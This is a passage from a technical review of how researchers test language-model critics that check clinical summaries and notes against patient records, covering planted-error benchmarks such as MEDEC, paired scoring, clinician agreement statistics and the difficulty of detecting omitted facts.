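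Chen and colleagues also counted the drafts for which the critic and the physician chose exactly the same codes. This share rose from 33% without context to 50% with it. A critic that never flagged anything would have scored 43%, because the physician found no errors in 43 of the drafts, so the critic beat that baseline only when it had context. Only one physician reviewed the drafts, so the study can't show how closely a second would have agreed with the first. The team also chose the drafts so that about half already had flags, which probably made errors more common than in routine use.

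### Splitting the text, and who writes the answer key

Labels also depend on how the text was split. If a sentence contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim, a clinician has to choose a single label for both. This may be why the clinicians in *VeriFact* agreed less on sentences than on claims. But splitting can also create nonsensical claims. For example, one sentence listed several tests and several negative findings, and Llama extracted from it the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

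Of the splitters Munnangi compared, Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. If a splitter drops a fact that contains an error, the critic may miss the error, and agreement on the remaining facts would not reveal the loss. The study used GPT-4o to judge 987,266 pairs of texts for whether one implied the other, and seven clinical experts labelled 1,036 of those pairs. Where two experts labelled the same pair, their agreement was 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's. The experts thus disagreed fairly often even though they had only two texts to compare and no long record to search.

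The checker in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* reduces each statement to an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, such as metoprolol, dosage, 50 mg daily and "on discharge". It then finds the most similar statement in the record and applies fixed rules for numbers, dates and negation. It uses no large language model to split or check the text. On 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, it reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82.

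The abstract doesn't say which verdict these figures refer to. If they refer to unsupported claims, the checker missed 18% of the errors. If they refer to supported claims, it wrongly flagged 18% of them, and the figures don't show how many errors it caught. Clinicians also reviewed the extracted statements before the checker used them. A hospital could hardly do that for every draft, so performance in routine use might be lower.

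*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures, but its reference labels came from a language model rather than clinicians. The model planted errors in hospital-course texts, and its list of changes was used as the labels. A manual check of a sample agreed with the labels about 97% of the time. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the critic caught 90.9% of statements that contradicted the record, with a precision of 76.5%. Before training on similar planted errors from other patients, the same critic had caught 43.0%. The result shows that a critic can learn to find a known kind of planted error. As the base-rate calculation showed, precision would fall on real drafts if they contained fewer errors than the test texts.

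Results varied widely by type of error. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

| Type of planted error | F1 after training |
|---|---|
| Wrong time | 0.63 |
| Wrong number | 0.60 |
| Wrong medicine or dose | 0.59 |
| Wrong test result | 0.48 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 0.28 |
| Reversed negation | 0.15 |
| Invented fact | 0.11 |

Some of the low scores may come from errors that the critic noticed but assigned to the wrong type. But invented facts, the type with the lowest score in the test, made up 38 of the critic's 45 flags when Ye and colleagues ran it on 25 summaries by Meditron-7B, a medical language model. No independent physician reviewed those flags, so the number that were right is unknown.

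### When people check the flags

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked all of their critic's initial flags by hand. The critic compared answers with European Society of Cardiology guidelines instead of a patient's record. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions without looking anything up, and the critic, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim about the guidelines against five retrieved passages. The team ran four methods of searching the guidelines three times each and collected 606 flags.

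| Result of the audit | Flags |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guideline | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim followed another version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the flags pointed to real hallucinations, and the best search method raised this to 51%. Counting every flag as a hallucination would therefore have given about twice the true number. The mistaken flags also affected the answers, because the software automatically rewrote the claims it flagged. Of the 49 genuine errors that remained flagged in the final answers, 17 came from these rewrites.

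To find out what the critic had missed, an internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found five that were wrong. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. The critic had accepted 14,274 claims, so it missed about 452 errors. It caught 284, which implies a detection rate of about 39%, although the uncertainty in the estimate allows anything from 23% to 75%. The same figures imply that the critic was right about roughly 95% of the claims it accepted or flagged, a higher percentage than the best result in *VeriFact*.

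The critic also gave different results from run to run. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations the internist had confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. At least one run had flagged each of these 59, so the true detection rates are probably lower. Repeating an inexpensive check is still an easy way to catch more errors, if people can handle the extra false alarms.

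A second opinion from another model gave only a limited improvement. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims again, along with 300 accepted ones. The two models agreed on 74.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.505. GPT-5.4 upheld 82% of the flags on real hallucinations, but also 48% of those on claims that agreed with the guideline. Showing only the flags that both models supported would raise precision from 47% to 61%, but would also drop 18% of the flagged hallucinations. Disagreement between the models also helped identify errors among the accepted claims. Of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 rejected, three were wrong, compared with two of the 89 other claims the internist reviewed.

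The weakest agreement was in a study of summaries for radiologists. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, had six language models summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients who had undergone abdominal scans. Three radiologists agreed on scores for each of the 180 summaries, and six other model setups also scored them. The setups' agreement with the radiologists on relevance reached 0.76 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Their agreement on whether a summary contained a hallucination was between 0.37 and 0.55.

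Agreement may be weaker than those values make it appear. With two raters, W equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their rankings, so unrelated ratings give a W of about 0.5. This holds only if W is corrected for ties. Yes-or-no ratings consist almost entirely of ties, so without the correction, agreement could be stronger than the reported values imply.

In the study by Borisov and colleagues, one judge accepted a statement that a patient abused alcohol, which appeared nowhere in the record. Another flagged a chest X-ray from 4 April 2025 as invented, although it was in the record. A third objected to "non-small-cell lung cancer" in a patient with squamous cell carcinoma, which is a type of non-small-cell lung cancer. The researchers advise against using such judges to look for hallucinations. Their judges were compressed models small enough to run on two consumer graphics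 cards, so larger models might do better.

### Why the results differ so much

Other judges agree well with clinicians when they score whole summaries. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-o3 mini rated summaries of patient records on the PDSQI-9, a scale of nine attributes including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The intraclass correlation with clinicians' scores was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for the physicians.

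An intraclass correlation is high when raters' scores for the same summary differ little compared with scores for different summaries. A judge can therefore correlate highly with clinicians by telling good summaries from poor ones, even if it doesn't find the same errors. Such a judge is good enough for comparing two generators, but not for showing a doctor which sentence to correct.

The judges in the radiology study also looked at whole summaries, but they gave a single yes-or-no answer about hallucinations. One overlooked sentence or one false alarm can reverse that answer, while it would change a score averaged over several attributes much less. The unit that the judge rates and the kind of answer it gives could therefore explain some of the gap between 0.82 and the radiology results, although the models, languages and statistics also differed.

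Agreement also depends on which source the critic checks against and how well it searches that source. Most of the model-written summaries in *VeriFact* agreed with the record because the model had written them from the same notes that the critic searched. Yet the critic's agreement with clinicians on sentences (AC1) was only 0.50 when it retrieved five facts with a simple search, compared with 0.92 when it retrieved 50 facts and ranked them better. So few of the sentences were unsupported that most of the extra disagreement must have been false alarms, caused by evidence that the search had missed. In the cardiology study, 87 of the 606 flags were on claims that another source or another version of the guideline supported.

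Clinicians disagree with each other, which limits how closely any critic can match their labels. The radiologists disagreed about what a summary should contain. Those who worked with cancer patients wanted the number of therapy cycles, which would be clutter for a colleague who reads screening scans. Some wanted a list of medicines, while others thought it unnecessary. This kind of disagreement affects relevance and completeness most, yet the judges matched the radiologists better on those than on hallucinations.

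That result seems to conflict with the conclusion of Genovese and colleagues that judges agree best with clinicians on objective criteria such as factuality. One study supporting that conclusion tested judges on answers to patients' questions, and the judges matched clinicians on scientific consensus 97.6% of the time. But the clinicians' ratings were heavily skewed, with few answers in the most serious categories. High agreement on such a set may be a poor measure of how well a judge finds the rare bad answer, just as 93% was for the invented critic that flagged nothing.

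### What agreement with labels cannot show

A test that treats the majority label as the truth can't show that a critic is better than the clinicians who wrote the labels. If two of three clinicians overlook the cardiology entry showing that warfarin was stopped, the reference label for "continued on warfarin" will be "supported", and a critic that correctly flags the sentence will be marked wrong. An audit of the flags can correct this, because the reviewer rechecks each claim the critic disputed. But a reviewer who knows a claim was flagged may look harder for a problem, so the internist's blind review of accepted claims was a useful addition.

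Labels attached to claims can't measure omissions, since a missing fact has no claim to label. They also tend to count a wrong date and a wrong anticoagulant as one error each. A critic could reach 90% agreement by judging every harmless detail correctly while missing the few errors that would hurt someone. To rule this out, a study would have to report the detection rate for serious errors separately and include enough of them to give a stable figure. If serious hallucinations are as rare in real drafts as in the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, clinicians would have to label about 15,500 sentences to find 100 of them.

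## Tests with wrong or invented statements planted in the text

Researchers can plant errors in a text instead of searching for natural ones. They change one statement in a text they believe is correct and record the change, so they know which sentence a critic should flag. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses planted errors because natural ones are rare, hard to predict, different from model to model and expensive to label. Planting also produces pairs of texts that differ only in the error, so a critic that flags both texts in a pair has not reacted to the error.

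The method assumes that planted errors resemble the ones generators make. If planted errors are easier to notice, a test will overstate the critic's detection rate. The critic that Ye and colleagues trained was far better at finding wrong times than invented facts, so its average also depends heavily on how many of each the test designers planted. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, warns that results on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones.

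### MEDEC, a benchmark without a source

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) is the first public benchmark for finding errors in clinical notes. It has 3,848 short texts, each either correct or containing exactly one error. The five error types are diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy and causal organism (the microbe behind an infection). The team chose these types based on the most common kinds of questions in medical board exams.

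Most of the texts (3,360) started as exam questions. Annotators wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the scenario. In one text, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The text gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), but the right answer is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (thickened heart muscle). The other 488 texts are real notes from hospitals in Washington state. Medical students altered 244 of these, and each planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

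MEDEC gives a model only the note, with no transcript or record to compare it with, so it tests whether the model can spot a statement that makes no medical sense or conflicts with the rest of the text. A model would probably miss the warfarin and ramipril errors in the earlier examples, because both are medically plausible.

Two doctors did the same task on 569 of the 925 test notes and classified 79.6% and 71.6% of them correctly. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70.2%, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 67.5%. These scores are similar, but the published detection rates for each error type imply very different behaviour.

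| Model | Notes with an error flagged (of 475) | Correct notes flagged (of 450) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 297 (63%) | 98 (22%) | 70.2% |
| o1-preview | 452 (95%) | 278 (62%) | 67.5% |

o1-preview caught nearly every error, more than either doctor did, but it also flagged most of the correct notes.

Scores changed little after a year of progress in language models. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, gave the original prompt to four models from 2025. Grok 4 scored 67.4%, GPT-5 66.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.7%. The team then used a program to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, based on feedback about the model's mistakes in the training notes. With the best rewritten prompt, GPT-5 scored 78.5%, between the two doctors' scores.

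The new prompt told the model to be conservative, accept reasonable variations in practice and correct only what was clearly wrong. It also included some medical facts, such as the usual cause of a particular heart infection. GPT-5 was evidently already capable of a much better score, and much of the problem was that it flagged errors too readily. Its score improved even more on the hospital notes than on the exam texts, although the program had learned only from exam texts. GPT-5 still scored 72.9% on the hospital notes, below both doctors (76.0% and 77.2%).

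Stronger models have come out since. AIMS's *MedHELM MEDEC*, a Stanford page with results for 13 models on the 597 exam-based test notes, lists the benchmark as not saturated. Even a high score would need careful interpretation. About half the test notes contain an error, and the prompt tells the model that a note has either one error or none, whereas a critic that reads real drafts has neither piece of information.

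### Scoring the notes in pairs

On a test where half the notes contain an error, a critic that flags every note catches all the errors with 50% precision, giving it an F1 score of 0.67, which looks respectable. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, avoided rewarding this behavior by counting a pair of notes as correct only if the model flagged the altered note and did not flag the unaltered version. Under this rule, a critic that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random with even odds scores 25% on average.

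One study tested 15 open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, on MEDEC's exam texts and three similar sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each model's pair score was the share of pairs in which it judged both the correct note and its altered version correctly. Thirteen of the 15 had pair scores below 25%. On the MEDEC texts, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest pair scores. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, flagged 94% of altered notes across the four sets, but also 93% of correct ones. The best open-weight model on the MEDEC texts got 24.3% of pairs right, compared with 42.3% for GPT-5 mini, a smaller commercial model.

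A model can score below 25%, the result expected from coin tosses, and still have some ability to detect errors. Coin tosses give the two notes in a pair independent verdicts, but a model tends to give two nearly identical notes the same verdict, which makes it fail the pair. Qwen3 32B, the best open-weight model overall, got 28% of pairs right. It flagged 69% of altered notes and 49% of correct ones, so it did react to the errors, but it would overwhelm a doctor with false alarms.

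Zhang and Beheshti also looked at the evidence the models cited. When a model flagged both notes in a MEDEC pair, it cited the planted error in the altered note about 70% of the time. They conclude that models can find the relevant sentence but can't judge it. But a model could also cite that sentence without noticing anything wrong, because the diagnosis or treatment is the obvious place to look in a text made from an exam question. In 38% of the pairs where the model flagged both notes, it cited the matching sentence in the correct note as well. A critic would have no such hint when checking for a hallucinated dose in a list of eight correct medicines.

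Every error in these sets replaces a correct statement with a wrong one. None of the sets has errors made by removing a fact from the note, which Fox and colleagues found critics miss far more often.

### Unsafe actions in a patient's record

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the paired method to a task that does have a source. It tested critics of AI agents that look up results and place orders in a patient's record, so the planted errors were in actions rather than prose. The agents worked in MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 100 de-identified patients.

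Ghafouri collected 193 runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of rules. Agents produced 137 of them, and Ghafouri scripted the other 56 from the benchmark's reference solutions. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies of these runs, each with a single planted fault. The eight types of fault were a wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a wrong unit, an ignored laboratory result, a skipped laboratory check, a misreported value, an order reported but never placed, and a wrong code for a test, drug or referral. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that critics weren't simply reacting to any change.

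Six open-weight models judged every run separately. The main measure, paired discrimination, is

Δ = P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | its correct original)

Discrimination is 0 for a critic that flags everything and 1 for a perfect critic. When the critics saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their discrimination was about zero. They could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged, because the text they saw was the same with or without the fault. When they also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and what the record returned, and were instructed to check each step, average discrimination rose to 0.75.

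| Critic | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 |

The last column is not exactly the difference between the other two because many correct runs belong to more than one pair. Combining all six critics raised discrimination only to about 0.85, since they mostly missed the same faults. Adding a rule-based checker helped more, raising the share of faults caught from 87% with a majority of the critics to 97%. The rules caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong codes, all of which the majority caught.

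MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained further on medical material, did worse than the general model. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which every other critic caught. Zhang and Beheshti found the opposite on their notes, where MedGemma got 23% of pairs right and Gemma 10%. The tasks may explain the difference, because recognising an error in MEDEC usually takes medical knowledge, while a critic can find many of the faults in the agents' runs by comparing a number or a code with the record.

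The critics flagged faulty runs by agents from their own model family ten percentage points less often than faulty runs by other agents. That gap disappeared once Ghafouri accounted for the types of fault in each group.

Precision also falls here when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest critic's flags would be right if 1% of actions were faulty, and 63% would be right if 5% were faulty. Paired discrimination doesn't reflect this, because it gives a missed fault and a false alarm the same weight, so a hospital that chose its critic by discrimination alone could pick the wrong one. For example, gpt-oss 20B comes fifth in the table, but it would reach a precision of roughly 40% at a 1% fault rate because it flags so few correct runs.

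The results may not apply directly to clinical notes, because an order has separate fields for the patient, the drug and the dose, and the agents' tasks were short. The fault most like an error in a note is the misreported value, where the agent states a result that contradicts the record. It was also the hardest to catch, with a discrimination of 0.45. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the critics raised that figure by 0.18. Ghafouri read 40 of the critics' explanations for passing a run as safe, and nine acknowledged the contradiction. Those critics had detected the error but not classified it as making the run unsafe, so prompting critics to check whether each statement matched the record might have caught more.

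### Errors that a checklist does not anticipate

Benchmarks for medical chatbots often use rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer to a particular question should meet. A language model checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in chatbot answers to see whether the scores would change.

The team compiled 13 types of error from the medical literature, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers, and a Gemini model planted one error in a copy of each without seeing the rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's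 management.

On all three benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often received the same score. One of these ties involved a hundredfold change in a dose. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, the within-pair AUROC was 0.599, with ties counted as half. It was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 on HealthBench.

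Some ties are reasonable, because the reviewers did not consider every planted error serious. But they largely agreed that wrong doses and thresholds, such as a mistaken blood pressure target, mattered. The rubrics were especially poor at detecting these errors, because a rubric can detect a wrong dose only if one of its criteria mentions the dose. In a preliminary experiment with another set of paired answers, removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered the AUROC on the hardest errors from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

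Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but only because the researchers knew what they had planted. They also tried a claim-by-claim checker that searched for outside evidence. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but also at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, because nobody had verified the originals. Tests that plant errors in model-written text generally have this weakness, since the "correct" version may already contain errors.

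Like a rubric, a critic that reviews a discharge summary against a fixed list of questions could miss errors the questions don't cover. Comparing every claim with the record avoids the need to predict which facts will be wrong.

### Whether planted errors can stand in for natural ones

Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones, depending on how researchers make them. *MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) contains 828,974 medical statements, about half of them false. The team made some of the false ones by swapping details between patients' notes, so that one patient's note came with another patient's medicines. Language models seldom make such crude mistakes. The team also had Llama 3.3 70B assess the statements and discarded those where its verdict differed from the intended label, including 18% of the statements drawn from clinical notes. This filter removes badly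 made statements, but it can also remove errors that are merely hard to detect.

In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested the same detectors on both planted and natural errors. They started with transcripts of consultations and the matching notes. To create a hallucination, they left the note alone and changed the transcript. If a note mentioned knee pain, for example, a language model rewrote the conversation so that nobody mentioned the patient's knee, which left "knee pain" in the note without support. The team made 570 such transcripts with different numbers of facts removed, and medical scribes checked them.

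For the natural set, four language models wrote notes from the conversations, and clinical experts labelled each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or correct. The team counted the first three as errors, then measured the correlation between each detector's score and the number of errors, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

| Detector | Facts removed from the transcript | Natural errors |
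|---|---|---|
| FENICE (general-purpose) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SummaC, zero-shot version (general-purpose) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore (general-purpose) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One prompt that counts unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| One prompt that lists unsupported facts | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Extracted facts, compared by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Extracted facts, compared by numerical similarity (BioBERT) | 0.42 | 0.37 |

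FENICE, which checks each claim with an entailment model, ranked first of 19 detectors on planted errors but 13th on natural ones. A simple count of shared words scored 0.12 on natural errors, slightly better than FENICE. Anyone choosing a detector from the planted results alone would have picked one that barely responded to natural errors. The two detectors in the last rows scored almost the same as FENICE on planted errors but kept most of their performance on natural ones.

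Scores on the planted and natural sets were still correlated, at about 0.65 across all 19 detectors, although many of the detectors are variants of one another. Detectors that did poorly on the planted set usually did poorly on the natural one, with exceptions such as the prompt that lists unsupported facts.

One reason for the difference may be that the planted errors were unusually clear-cut. After the rewriting, the transcript contained nothing about the patient's knee, whereas a natural error often distorts something the patient did say, so a detector finds a related passage and has to decide whether it supports the statement. The number of errors per note may also have varied less in the natural set, which would lower every correlation but would not alone explain why FENICE fell so much further than the detectors that compare extracted facts. The natural set also included inferences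 among its errors, a choice that Vachhani and colleagues showed can change a critic's results a great deal.

The best correlation on natural errors was 0.37, so even that detector's score accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the number of errors. The correlation also can't show whether a detector found the right sentences. But the detectors based on extracted facts, which BN and colleagues had developed on planted errors, did transfer to natural ones. This suggests that researchers can sensibly use planted errors to build a critic and natural errors to test whether it works.

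*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a more successful transfer from planted to real errors, though outside medicine. It trained critics on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. The best critic caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews (about 252), so only 7% of its flags pointed to a real error.

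## Tests with facts removed from the note

Researchers can also plant an error by deleting a fact from a complete note. Omissions are harder for a critic to flag than invented facts because there is no passage in the draft for it to mark, as with the penicillin allergy missing from the telephone note.

Language models struggle to notice missing text even in simple documents. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), which Fox and colleagues cite, models saw a document and an edited copy side by side. They found inserted text with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deleted text. *AbsenceBench* attributes the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, because it has nothing to act on where words are missing. Putting a placeholder at each gap recovered much of the loss. This would not help with a clinical note, because whoever inserted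 the placeholder would already know what was missing.

Omissions can also be the more dangerous kind of error. *dont ignore omissions* (Reiter, 2026) describes a study in which language models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of medical cases, and 76% of those were omissions. In three published audits of AI scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

### Listing the facts before reading the note

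*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) measures what language models leave out when they summarise a patient's history from a conversation. GPT-4 first lists the facts in the conversation, so that it has something to check the summary against. It then marks the facts that the summary omits, even in part, so "pain" does not count as a full record of "severe pain". Next, it suggests up to ten possible diagnoses and grades each fact as critical, important or other. The penalty for omitting a fact is 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

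The grade alone could undervalue a fact that points to an unlikely diagnosis. GPT-4 therefore also groups the facts that support or refute each diagnosis, putting together those that reflect the same process in the body, such as pain and swelling from inflammation. A fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*, because losing one of several related facts does less harm than losing the only one. The total for a summary is

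score = Σ max(*i*, *u*)

where the sum runs over the omitted facts, *i* is the penalty for importance and *u* is the fact's highest uniqueness score.

In one example, a 49-year-old woman sees a doctor about tiredness and dizziness. The summary's omissions total 1.8: her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three facts that score 0.1 each, including a trip to the mountains of Vermont. But the trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry. If GPT-4 had listed that diagnosis and found no similar fact to support it, the trip would have scored 1. The weights therefore depend on which diagnoses GPT-4 lists.

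Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts and broadly agreed with the metric. However, the metric was designed to compare generators and has no threshold for flagging a note.

### Building notes with a known gap

To test whether critics can flag omissions, researchers need notes known to lack a particular fact. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes for this purpose in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Researchers often score a machine's note against a clinician's note from a public collection of mock consultations. But when the team had a model audit 98 of these clinicians' notes against their transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The model found an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57, a British collection, and 7.1 in ACI-Bench, an American one.

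Missing facts were the most common discrepancy. Others turned uncertainty into fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. These discrepancies make the notes unsuitable as an answer key, because a critic that correctly flagged a missing fact would be penalized whenever the clinician had left it out too. They don't mean that the clinicians wrote bad notes, since the audit was strict and PriMock57's notes are brief by design.

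The team took its answer key from the transcripts instead. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three more model checks looked for unsupported facts, trivia and information from outside the transcript. The researchers tested this method on consultations they had written themselves, along with their own lists of facts, and it recovered 646 of 650 facts. The team then used each list to correct the clinician's note, deleted one fact from a copy of the corrected note, and had models from two families check that the fact was gone.

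Deleting facts was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Of 1,791 facts in the corrected notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. In 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, the pair failed the check, most often because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The team excluded the failed pairs and also built pairs in which they deliberately left part of the fact in the note.

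The main tests used 495 pairs from 112 consultations. In 202 pairs, the flawed note has an added or altered statement. The other 293 have an omission:

| What remains of the fact | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 |
| A fragment | 86 |
| A full restatement elsewhere in the note | 57 |

Models also graded the severity of each error. Without written definitions, two models barely agreed (a kappa of 0.18). A different pair, given definitions, reached 0.66. Where that pair disagreed, the team used the lower grade. About half of the omissions (151) were graded critical, meaning they could change a patient's care or create a safety risk.

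### Eight ways to ask

Fox and colleagues scored critics in two ways. Paired discrimination compares the critic's scores for the two notes in a pair:

*D* = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Ghafouri used the same name for Δ, the difference between two flag rates. For yes-or-no verdicts, *D* = (1 + Δ)/2, so that study's average Δ of 0.75 corresponds to a *D* of about 0.88.

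The second measure, single-note detection, is how often the critic flags a note with an omission when it sees only that note and the transcript. This matches use outside an experiment, where nobody has a complete version of the note to compare. The measure has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate on complete notes, because a critic that flagged every note would score 100%. The team considered a critic usable only if its false-alarm rate was 10% or lower.

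The eight critics all used GPT-5.4. They differed in whether the prompt asked only about unsupported statements or also about missing ones, whether the answer was yes/no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the model answered once or eight times.

| Prompt asks about | Answer | Times asked | *D*, added or altered | *D*, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
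| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
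| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The results in the first four rows are unsurprising, since those prompts didn't mention omissions. The last four are more damaging because their prompts did cover completeness. With these prompts, the yes-or-no critics flagged about 40% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged about a third of complete notes. The scored versions raised few false alarms but caught almost no omissions. A different threshold would not have fixed this, because the AUROC on omissions was at most 0.575 in all eight rows.

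The same best design did far better on MEDEC's wrong statements, with an AUROC of 0.811, even though it had no source to check them against. MEDEC's labels come from outside the study, so this result supports the finding that the design detects wrong statements better than omissions. Clinicians unconnected with the study have not labelled the omissions, so the omission results have no similar external check.

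### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

The team tried rewording the prompt for a critic that its company, Composo, already used in production. The original prompt told the model that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered the share of omission notes flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of complete notes, so the added instruction improved separation, but only slightly, to a *D* of 0.556.

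Automated rewriting of the prompt did no better. GEPA, a program that revises a prompt using feedback on its mistakes, was run on 45 consultations and selected its best prompt on another 20. For a critic that scored the whole note, that prompt raised *D* by 0.073 on those 20 consultations but by only 0.004 on 47 that were not used in tuning. The 0.004 gain was far smaller than the variation between runs, since three runs of the original prompt on the same notes had ranged from 0.531 to 0.649. A hospital that tuned a prompt on a few dozen notes could easily mistake a chance gain for a real improvement.

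In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much the same problem in chatbot answers to patients' questions. They tested three models with scoring schemes that ranged from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question. Excluding one circular comparison, the AUROC for telling incomplete answers from complete ones was between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

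Worked examples changed how often the critics flagged answers. On one set, the examples raised the F1 score of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a shift in the threshold for flagging and report that AUROC stayed flat. That is more accurate for the overall pattern than for individual models. In the same comparison, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

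Critics often reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When a critic and the reference both marked an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case, a clinician wanted a pregnant woman to be told to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the critic flagged the lack of a warning about pre-eclampsia. An automatic rewrite based on that flag would not have addressed the clinician's concern. GPT-5 mini compared the reasons, so the percentages also depend on its judgement.

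On HealthBench questions, critics that worked through the clinicians' own checklist reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93. This comparison is circular because GPT-4.1 had produced the reference labels from the same checklist, so the high scores show only that models largely agree on whether a listed item is present. On the other set, where a model had to write the checklist, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.51. A useful checklist is easier to produce for a visit note than for a chatbot answer, because a visit note has a transcript that determines what it should contain. Without a transcript, choosing the items is a matter of judgement.

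### Turning one question into forty

Fox and colleagues' main repair replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with a separate check for each fact. For the telephone consultation, it would work like this:

1. One model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically relevant facts, among them "penicillin caused a rash". In the tests, it listed about 39 facts per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest. An allergy would normally be critical.
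3. A third model reads the note and marks each fact as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent. Another check searches the note again for any fact marked absent.
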